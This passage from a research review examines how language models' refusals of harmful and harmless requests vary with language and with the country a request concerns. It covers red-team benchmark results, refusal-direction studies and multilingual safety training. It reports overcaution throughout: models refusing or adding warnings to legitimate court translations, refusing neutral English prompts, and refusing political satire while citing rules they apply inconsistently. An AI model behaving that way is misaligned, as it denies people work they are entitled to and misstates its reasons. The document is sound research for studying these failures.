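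The leading models almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. Among the national models, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant or incoherent ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation arises because an answer can't be counted in both groups. But two of the models with the fewest unsafe answers, the French-English CroissantLLM and the Turkish Kumru-2B, also scored near chance on a test of general knowledge. CroissantLLM's 8.0% rate of unsafe answers is therefore weak evidence of whether it has learned to decline harmful requests. Other national models did refuse properly.

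The leading models gave unsafe answers to an average of 34.5% of the requests for the United States and 57.0% of those for the United Arab Emirates. Both the language and the requests differed between the two countries, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. The rates are high because the researchers kept only requests that had already got past other models' safeguards. The rates varied much more between models than between countries, from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

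Grok 4.20 failed on 3.1% of the American requests, compared with 21–48% of those for other countries. The older Grok models showed the opposite pattern. The two studies used different requests, and xAI may have changed its training, but the result is a reason not to treat the English reversal as a fixed property of a company's models.

A separate part of the benchmark tested whether models notice cultural mistakes, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they symbolise death. The leading models pointed out the mistake 83.2% of the time when a short question was mainly about it, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer task. In many of the failures on longer tasks, therefore, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it.

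### Harmless sentences refused only in English

Language can also affect refusals of requests that aren't obviously harmful. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of social groups into 50 sentence openings, for example about what members of a group tend to do. They machine-translated the resulting 4,900 openings into Swahili and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete both versions. GPT-5.2 refused 169 (3.4%) of the English openings and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

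Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but no whole number of refusals out of 50 openings produces that rate. Thirty of the 169 refusals is 17.8%, so GPT-5.2 probably refused 30 of the 50 openings about a Black person, or 60%.

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng call these false refusals because the openings are neutral. That is debatable, since the openings invite generalisations about groups, and the study's judge found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English outputs. A developer might reasonably want a model to decline some of these openings. But it is hard to justify refusing an opening in English and accepting the same one in Swahili.

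The refusals also complicate the study's finding that GPT-5.2 produced more racial stereotypes in Swahili (51.2%) than in English (39.2%). The reported statistics imply about 600 openings about race in each language. If the judge counted the 104 English refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English sentences that GPT-5.2 completed was about 47%, and most of the gap disappears.

The Swahili openings contained translation errors, including some wrong names for groups. These could remove a few refusals but are unlikely to remove all of them, so their disappearance is good evidence of a language cue, though in only one model. The researchers' suggestion that GPT-5.2 reacts to English wording and not to meaning may go too far. OpenAI's smaller models gave unsafe answers to only 4–7% of MultiJail's requests across all ten languages, which would be impossible if they recognised harm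 only in English. GPT-5.2 may apply the same caution more weakly in Swahili, refusing plainly harmful requests but not borderline ones. Testing it on increasingly harmful Swahili requests would show which explanation is right.

### A court's translations

A single request can involve more than one language. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 such passages from public rulings and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English. They varied the languages of the passage, the instruction and the output to make 5,200 requests, then gave each request to five open models three times. Because this is legitimate work for a court, every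 refusal was an over-refusal.

The models differed both in how they showed caution and in which output language brought it on. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings. For translations, the other four models' rates were:

| Output language | Llama 3.3 refuses (%) | GPT-OSS refuses (%) | Apertus adds a warning (%) | Gemma 4 adds a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
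| French | 13.6 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 23.4 |
| Italian | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 20.2 |
| English | 5.4 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 41.2 |

Weak ability in some of the languages probably doesn't explain the differences, since all four have plenty of training text and the most sensitive language differs from model to model. Wuhrmann and colleagues think that developers applied safety training unevenly across languages. The German figures may be too low, because 71 of the passages were originally in German and translations of these into German had to start from a machine-translated version, which may have been milder. But that doesn't explain why Llama refused three times as often when translating into French as into Italian.

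The effect of the instruction's language is easier to interpret, because the passage and the output language stay the same and almost nothing else changes. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the output language multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Starting from a refusal rate of 5%, that would mean rates of about 8% and 12%. The study doesn't show why the instruction's language has this effect, but a disturbing passage may stand out more when the whole prompt is in one language.

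About 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour came from chance differences between answers to identical requests. Comparing one answer per language could therefore easily suggest a language effect where there is none.

### The cost of caution on harmless questions

A model can also be unhelpful without refusing. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with modified copies that rarely refuse. They used 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, and the modified copy's win rate was the "safety cost". If a model's Thai is poor, its copy's Thai should be about equally poor, so differences in ability between languages should largely cancel out.

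The table shows how much higher the cost was, on average, in the other five languages than in English. The middle column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, and the last column shows the result for ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous.

| Model | Extra cost outside English (points) | Answers of similar length | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
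| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | Not reported |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that making models safe consistently reduces the quality of their answers more in languages other than English. Their figures support this for two of the four models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. For these, most of the extra loss appeared only on questions that sound dangerous, which points to safety training rather than to general weakness in the language. But even for Gemma 3, the judge preferred the original model's answers overall. The modified copy's win rate was 17.5% in English and about 37% in the other languages.

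Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, refusal rates hardly changed, and the loss came mainly from less practical or less complete answers, so it would not show up in a comparison of refusal rates alone.

The researchers also say that many languages suffer a "double penalty" of higher cost and weaker protection. For Gemma 3, the difference in protection is slight. The original model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests was 78 percentage points lower than its copy's in English and 76–79 points lower in the other languages.

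A more controlled test compared two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One was also trained on 20,000 English safety examples, and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions in several languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. It was highest in English even though the version with safety training had been trained on less text in the other four languages, which should have made its answers in them worse and raised the cost there.

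This is causal evidence that caution learned from English examples has its strongest effect in English, at least in one small model. It is consistent with GPT-5.2's English-only refusals, but it doesn't explain why the effect is larger in other languages for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that they were trained on safety examples of uneven quality in several languages.

### Persian answers about antisemitism

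Safety training is also meant to make models challenge prejudice. *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how four chatbots did this in English and Persian. Researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 questions about that year's war with Iran, often with antisemitic premises. They asked each question ten times in each language and reported 800 answers. They describe only eight questions, which would give 640 answers, but one table includes a "Prompt 10", so they may have used ten.

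ADL found that every chatbot identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian. When a question suggested that Jews controlled Donald Trump, Grok's English answers called this a conspiracy theory without credible evidence, but some of its Persian answers denied it only "in the strictest sense". The report gives examples but no rates.

The report separates these differences in judgment from gaps in knowledge. ChatGPT's English answers contained almost 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. Several Persian answers from other chatbots treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun. The chatbots may have searched the web less often in Persian, although the report doesn't establish this. If they did, that could explain both the gaps in knowledge and the differences in judgment, because the English answers may have drawn on pages that already described the claims as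 antisemitic. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help separate the two.

One question used a word meaning "Jewlike", which is a common derogatory adjective in Persian but immediately recognizable as a slur in English, so the Persian and English versions are not quite equivalent. ADL suggests that models copy the way Persian texts use the word without comment, much as they may copy official wording from Chinese news.

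The comparison also depends on translation and on the readers' standards. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some key quotations. The analysis applied what the report calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. The examples suggest that language affects the chatbots' judgment. Measuring the effect would require readers who don't know each answer's original language, as in the experiment with Chinese and English answers about China.

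## Why refusals taught in English carry over to some languages and not others

A model that learned to refuse a request in English must do two things to refuse it in Swahili: detect the harm in the Swahili request, and then react to it as it would in English. Either step can fail, and counting refusals doesn't show which one did. Some researchers have therefore measured what happens inside models before they answer. Others have changed the mix of languages in safety training to see how far refusals spread to other languages.

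### How much safety work covers other languages

Most published safety research is about English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications from Association for Computational Linguistics venues between 2020 and 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, and excludes the 28% unrelated to language model safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

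These counts measure researchers' attention, not what companies train on. Public datasets are slightly better evidence of that. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. It also cites a 2026 systematic review, led by Krasnodębska, that blames weak multilingual safety on reliance on English data, thin coverage of low-resource languages and tests that miss cultural differences.

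Companies disclose little about their safety training. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with a published system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of the other companies may have done this work without reporting it.

A multilingual test that reports only an average score can hide a model's poor performance in one language. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored only 18 in Bengali.

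### Refusal as a direction inside the model

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at one layer, just after the end of each request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf r=\bar{\mathbf x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

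Work on English in 2024 found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. For such a direction $\mathbf r$, the projection $\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf r/\lVert\mathbf r\rVert$ measures how far a new request with activation $\mathbf x$ lies along it.

A model can refuse at different rates in two languages even when they share the same refusal direction. Suppose it refuses whenever a request's projection onto that direction is above 2, and projections vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones 0, so the model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. In Korean, harmful requests average 2.5 and harmless ones 0.5, so it refuses 69% of the harmful requests and 7% of the harmless ones. Both errors are more common in Korean because the two kinds of request lie closer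 together along the direction.

### A shared direction with weaker separation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured the refusal direction in 14 languages. They machine-translated English requests into the other 13 and calculated each language's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At the layer where they measured refusal, the directions were roughly parallel across languages.

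Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations reduced its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one. A refusal signal from one language can therefore trigger refusals in others, but these results don't show that a harmful request in Korean produces a strong enough signal by itself.

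The directions may also look more alike than they are. Before calculating them, the researchers dropped harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. The similarity therefore describes only harmful requests that the model was already likely to refuse, and leaves out the failures, which most need explaining.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each request is to requests of its own kind with how close it is to requests of the other kind. A score of 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

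| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe answers (%) | Llama: separation | Gemma 2 9B: unsafe answers (%) | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models tested, including Qwen2.5 7B. Separation explains refusals less well among the other languages. Llama has no better separation in German than in Thai, yet it gives unsafe answers about a third as often in German. Its second-best separation is in Yoruba, where its refusals are by far the worst.

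Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group too close to the harmless ones in Llama's activations. Llama may instead separate the two along a direction that doesn't trigger refusal. This is plausible because later work they cite shows that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently. The silhouette score uses the whole activation, so it would count that as separation too. Comparing projections onto the refusal direction alone would be a better test. Some of the Yoruba failures may also come from translation, because a machine translated both the requests and the answers the grader read.

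### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the study on Qwen2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, which is close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic.

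The model gave unsafe answers to 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction lowered the rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Separation followed refusals much more closely in this model than in Llama. It was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

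Transfer was also asymmetric. When Ivanova intervened on each language's direction, the English one strongly affected refusals in all four languages. The Belarusian one had a strong effect in all but Bashkir, where its effect was weak. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little effect, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that how much the languages share the direction depends on how well the model already refuses in the source language.

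The asymmetry is real, but it may be due more to how refusal was measured than to separate mechanisms for refusal. If a model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, the average difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir requests mostly reflects their different topics rather than refusal. Ivanova's claim that the two directions do not reliably affect any language also seems too strong. The reported figures imply that the Tajik direction produced about 63% of the largest possible change in Belarusian and 30% in English.

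Measuring at one fixed layer can miss a signal that appears elsewhere in the model. At the layer where the English direction was strongest, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it. The similarity to English was greater in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier layers for Tajik. The results come from a single model, and no native speaker checked the machine translations. Ivanova checked them through Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir.

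### Local forms of harm

All these requests started out in English, so they leave out insults, scams and political threats that make sense only in one place. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, collected requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in two forms. Native speakers first corrected machine translations of English requests, then rewrote each one to fit local culture and ways of speaking while keeping the harmful intent.

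The researchers measured how much of the English refusal signal survived in each language $\ell$:

$$R_\ell=\frac{\mathbf r_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf r_\ell}{\mathbf r_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf r_{\text{en}}}=\cos\theta\;\frac{\lVert\mathbf r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf r_{\text{en}}\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. English scores 100% by definition. The score falls if the other language's direction points elsewhere, or if its harmful and harmless requests lie closer together.

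The main results cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the literal translations, 11 of the 12 model-language combinations retained less than 10% of the signal, and six of those scores were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. The cosine there was 0.46, which implies that the gap between harmful and harmless requests was about 59% as long as in English.

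Rewriting the requests for the local culture had a much smaller effect than translating them, lowering the retained signal by about one percentage point on average and 3.2 points at most. In most cases, there was little signal left to lose after translation. But for Llama in Swahili, where some signal had survived, the literal and local versions scored almost the same (27.3% and 27.7%). The change of language therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss in these models.

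Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but fail to connect them to refusal. This fits one of their examples, in which Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But native speakers also found many answers that repeated the prompt, switched languages or broke down into garbled script, especially in Twi and Amharic. Weak language ability is a likelier explanation for those. The study also has no comparison language between English and the four African ones. Llama refuses well in German, so running the same measurement on German would show whether a low score predicts unsafe answers.

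In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested seven larger models, all leading open ones, on local harms. They replaced the harmful words in English requests with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots with generic harmful terms, local names or harmless terms. Five of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the local versions than to the generic ones on one test set, and six did on the other.

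When the two versions of a request differed only in the slot, they caused failures about equally often, but on different requests. Of the requests that made a model fail in at least one version, fewer than half did so in both. The researchers see this as a reason to test local harms separately. But swapping one generic term for another also often changed whether a model failed, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with local culture. The result is still a good reason to test more versions of each request.

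### English-only and multilingual training

The measurements suggest that refusals taught in English carry over best to languages that a model already connects closely with English. Training experiments can test this more directly by varying the languages in which refusals are taught.

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from two versions of Llama 3.1 in which others had disabled refusals, so that new refusals would be easy to see. They trained these models to prefer the refusals, using direct preference optimization on different mixes of languages. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests per language.

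| Training data | Examples | 8B model: unsafe answers (%) | 70B model: unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The paper concludes that training in English alone is not enough. The 70B model's results support this. After English-only training, it almost never gave unsafe answers in English, but it did so 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The 8B model's results don't support it, because English-only training worked better than training on all 12 languages. The paper says the 12-language mix had the lowest rates of unsafe answers for both models, but its 8B results contradict this.

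One reason may be that the 8B model switched languages after English-only training. The share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it answered a Slovak question with an English refusal, the answer would count as safe, though the user might not be able to read it.

The 12-language set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement may come from seeing more examples rather than more languages. Training on 2,889 examples spread over all 12 languages would separate the two effects.

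For the 70B model, most of the refusal behaviour carried over from English. In the six lower-resource languages, English-only training cut unsafe answers from 68.7% to 9.1%. Training on the six high-resource languages cut them to 5.2%, and adding examples in the lower-resource languages cut them to 0.8%. The model seems to have learned something more general than refusing in English, since it would otherwise have improved much less, but what it learned was weaker in some languages.

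However, the models had learned to refuse in several languages before anyone disabled those refusals, so English training may have restored the older behaviour instead of teaching a new rule that carried over to other languages. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues in the previous section avoided this problem by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. In that experiment, English safety examples had their strongest effect in English.

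Separate runs that each trained the 8B model in a single language showed an asymmetry like Ivanova's. After training in English, 6.2% of the model's answers in Latvian were unsafe, while after training in Latvian, 35.0% of its answers in English were unsafe. Transfer was better between closely related languages such as Polish and Czech.

RefusEU also can't show whether a model has learned to refuse only harmful requests. The right answer in every training example was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data just as well. The researchers checked general knowledge and fluency, which changed little in most runs, but they didn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public model trained on RefusEU with the MultiJail requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers outside English was 0.0%, even though most of those languages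 were not in RefusEU. The refusals could have transferred extremely well, but a model that refused nearly every sensitive question would get the same score.

### Languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues trained their models on harmful and harmless versions of the same templates. The two versions have much the same wording, so a model can't get both right just by reacting to the language or form of the question. The training data covered 44 languages, including English, and the test covered 60. Results in the other 16 show whether refusals carry over to languages outside the safety data.

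The table compares three models before and after training. The over-refusal figures are averages calculated from the published results for each of the 16 held-out languages.

| Model | Unsafe answers, trained languages except English (%) | Unsafe answers, held-out languages (%) | Over-refusal, held-out languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |
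| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |

Apertus provides the best evidence in these experiments that a model learned a principle. In languages with no new safety examples, it became better at refusing harmful requests and slightly less likely to refuse harmless ones. Transfer is easier for held-out languages with close relatives in the training data, such as Galician, which is related to Portuguese. But Basque has no known relatives, and the rate of unsafe answers in it still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Transfer was much weaker in two African languages, Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%) and Hausa (11.1% to 6.9%).

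Olmo learned something cruder, as the language itself seems to have become a cue for caution. Its over-refusal rate in English hardly changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%, while its average in the other languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. In Swahili it rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Outside English, Olmo gave unsafe answers less often but also refused harmless requests more often. Adding languages to safety training can therefore replace one proxy with another, even when the data include harmless examples.

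Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals may be correct and the over-refusal figures may be too high. But doubtful labels probably don't explain Olmo's increase, because they should have raised over-refusal in English too, and it did not rise there.

The training also lowered all three models' scores on a test of school maths, by between 7 and 16 points. The study didn't include a comparison model trained on English templates alone, so it doesn't show how many of the 44 languages were necessary.

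### Training only the parts that languages share

If a model uses some of the same neurons to refuse in different languages, training those neurons might help in all of the languages at once. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, and for links between such neurons in neighbouring layers. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway. Part of the English pathway also appears in other languages. They trained only the parameters attached to the English pathway, less than 1% of each model, on harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation.

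Their analysis extends the gradient formula used earlier for dialects, and it suggests why transfer varies between languages. With $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_\ell$ as the gradients for refusals in English and in language $\ell$, restricted to the shared part of the pathway, the loss on refusals in language $\ell$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_\ell\approx-\eta\big(g_\ell\cdot g_{\text{en}}+\alpha\lVert g_\ell\rVert^2\big),$$

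where $\eta$ is again the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight given to examples in that language. The first term is the help that comes from English examples, and it can be close to zero or negative if the two gradients disagree. The second is the help from examples in the language itself, which is never negative. If both gradients have length 1 and their similarity is 0.1, adding examples in the other language with equal weight makes the improvement 11 times as large.

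The results fit this account. Averaged over ten languages, Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the MultiJail requests with English data only, and to 8.3% with English and translated data. For Gemma 2 9B, which was better at refusing to begin with, the figures were 3.9% and 2.3%. As with RefusEU, the multilingual set may also have helped because it was larger.

Which parameters were trained also mattered. In a separate test of Qwen3 across 12 languages, 8.3% of answers were unsafe after training the safety pathway, compared with 26.9% after training an equal number of randomly chosen pathways and 24.5% after training the whole model. In Gemma, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters did as well on MultiJail as the pathway method (both 2.5%), so targeting the pathway isn't always necessary.

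To test transfer, Gemma was trained five times, each time without one language, and then tested on that language. Unsafe answers to MultiJail requests fell in every left-out language, from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The Bengali result suggests that some languages still need training examples of their own.

There is less evidence on harmless requests. On 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, refusals became rarer after training in Gemma and Llama but rose in Qwen3 from 4 questions (1.6%) to 14 (5.6%). Those questions were all in English. The multilingual check used ordinary exam questions, which the models almost never refused before or after training. Given Olmo's results, a more informative test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, asked in the languages left out of training.

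## Refusals that depend on the country a request concerns or comes from

Even when requests are all in English, a model, or the company's software around it, can respond differently depending on the country involved. A user may ask for a poem mocking the King of Thailand, send a question from Russia, or mention growing up in Iran.

### Criticism of ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a body of experts that rules on what Meta's platforms should allow. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

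In March 2026 the researchers sent English prompts from Australia to ten models from six companies. The prompts concerned five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). Each had four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole. Seven prompts covered three kinds of request:

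- critical material, either a flyer for a protest in that country or a satirical limerick;
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it;
- a justification of violence against the target, or a limerick endorsing it.

The researchers ran every combination five times and got 13,524 usable answers. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was a flyer or limerick without any criticism, or if it gave both sides when the prompt asked for yes or no. Their automatic labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

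On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* reports rates of 45% for China and 43% for Thailand, compared with 9% for the United States and 8% for Britain. The other requests showed no such gap. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, and over 90% of requests involving violence.

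The researchers tested the gap with a mixed model, which accounts for differences in refusal rates between models, countries and targets. They estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.63 times as high for the restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. At that ratio, a model that refuses 10% of requests about a permissive country would refuse about 49% of requests about a restrictive one, with the confidence interval corresponding to a range of 23% to 75%. The simple averages give a ratio of only about 3.2 because they pool models that refuse almost nothing with models that refuse most requests.

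The interval is wide partly because the study has only ten jurisdictions. The interval also doesn't account for how much the gap might change with different wording, since the study used only one flyer prompt and one limerick prompt.

### Differences between models

The Oversight Board gives both refusal rates for eight of the ten models. It calls two of them Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it tested Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

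| Model | Permissive jurisdictions (%) | Restrictive jurisdictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The overall average was 34%, so the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. Opus also refused 47.5% of requests about free countries (Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States).

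Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Opus refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan. Sonnet refused 47.5%, compared with 7.5% in the other four permissive countries. (Most of the other rows in the published table on Taiwan seem to have the wrong model's name, since the table lists refusals for Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing.) The models may be reacting to Taiwan as a sensitive subject in general. Taiwanese law can't explain these refusals, and a bias toward Beijing can't either, because Beijing would be unlikely to object to a flyer against Taiwan's president.

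Some models justified refusals with a general rule that they did not apply to every leader. Sonnet refused four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and wrote in one refusal that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers each against Donald Trump and King Charles. It refused every flyer against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi on the grounds that it doesn't critique world leaders, but wrote every flyer requested against Trump, Charles and the leaders of Chile, Japan, Taiwan and Turkey.

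These cases show that the models did not follow the stated rule. They don't show which rule the models did follow, because a model's explanation of its refusal is also generated text and can be wrong about the cause.

### Why a model might refuse

One possible cause is that censorship leaves a model less criticism of some governments to learn from, but this seems a weak explanation for refusals in English, which has plenty of writing against Xi and the Saudi crown prince. A model that had learned little criticism should also write a vague flyer rather than refuse. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against Xi, but it had clearly learned the criticism, because whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive jurisdiction, it advised against it, nearly always on human rights grounds.

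Legal caution learned during tuning is a more plausible explanation. All six companies tell users not to break local laws, and models learn to decline to help with crimes. A model might learn from such examples to refuse whatever is illegal in the country a prompt mentions, when the developers meant the country where the user is. Gemini 3 Pro cited criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Turkey is a counterexample. It enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan.

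Deliberate policy probably explains some of DeepSeek's behaviour. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion favourable to the authorities in all 60 of its answers about China. Deliberate policy is a less likely explanation for Google, since a company-wide rule should have affected Gemini 3 Flash as well as Gemini 3 Pro. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor suggests that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

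Risk to the user may also help explain the refusals. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and handing out a flyer is riskier than reading a limerick at home. The opinions they gave are consistent with this. Models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments (odds ratio 0.12, interval 0.02 to 0.82), but more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against them (5.52, interval 1.34 to 22.73). When models said there was no good reason to protest, they mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers about restrictive governments and 12% of the 145 answers about permissive ones. Most of the difference came from Llama and the two DeepSeek models, which answered more of these questions than the cautious models did.

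The wording of the flyer prompt makes this explanation more credible. It began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume the user would hand out the flyer there. The Oversight Board warns that people protesting against China in Brisbane might not get help, but no prompt described such a protest. The prompts came from Australia, but nothing in their text showed this.

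Concern about protesters' safety probably doesn't fully explain the refusals, though. Even if Sonnet refused every flyer about the restrictive jurisdictions, its average refusal rate of 59% implies that it also refused roughly 18% of the limericks, which involved no protest.

Other studies disagree about how much the country matters. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested refusals on existing controversial and censored material. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 refused political content that showed hardly any malicious intent, but the pattern of refusals did not vary by country. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), by contrast, Llama 3.1 refused in 43 of 60 responses concerning North Koreans and 20 of 60 concerning Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. That paper also notes that standard bias tests discard refusals before scoring, so they would miss this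 difference.

Whether a low refusal rate helps or harms a national group can depend on what the request is for. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared refusal rates for requests that targeted national groups. The rates were among the lowest for requests targeting Americans, Canadians and the French, and among the highest for those targeting Mexicans. If a request is meant to demean a group, refusing it protects the group, so a low refusal rate is a disadvantage here.

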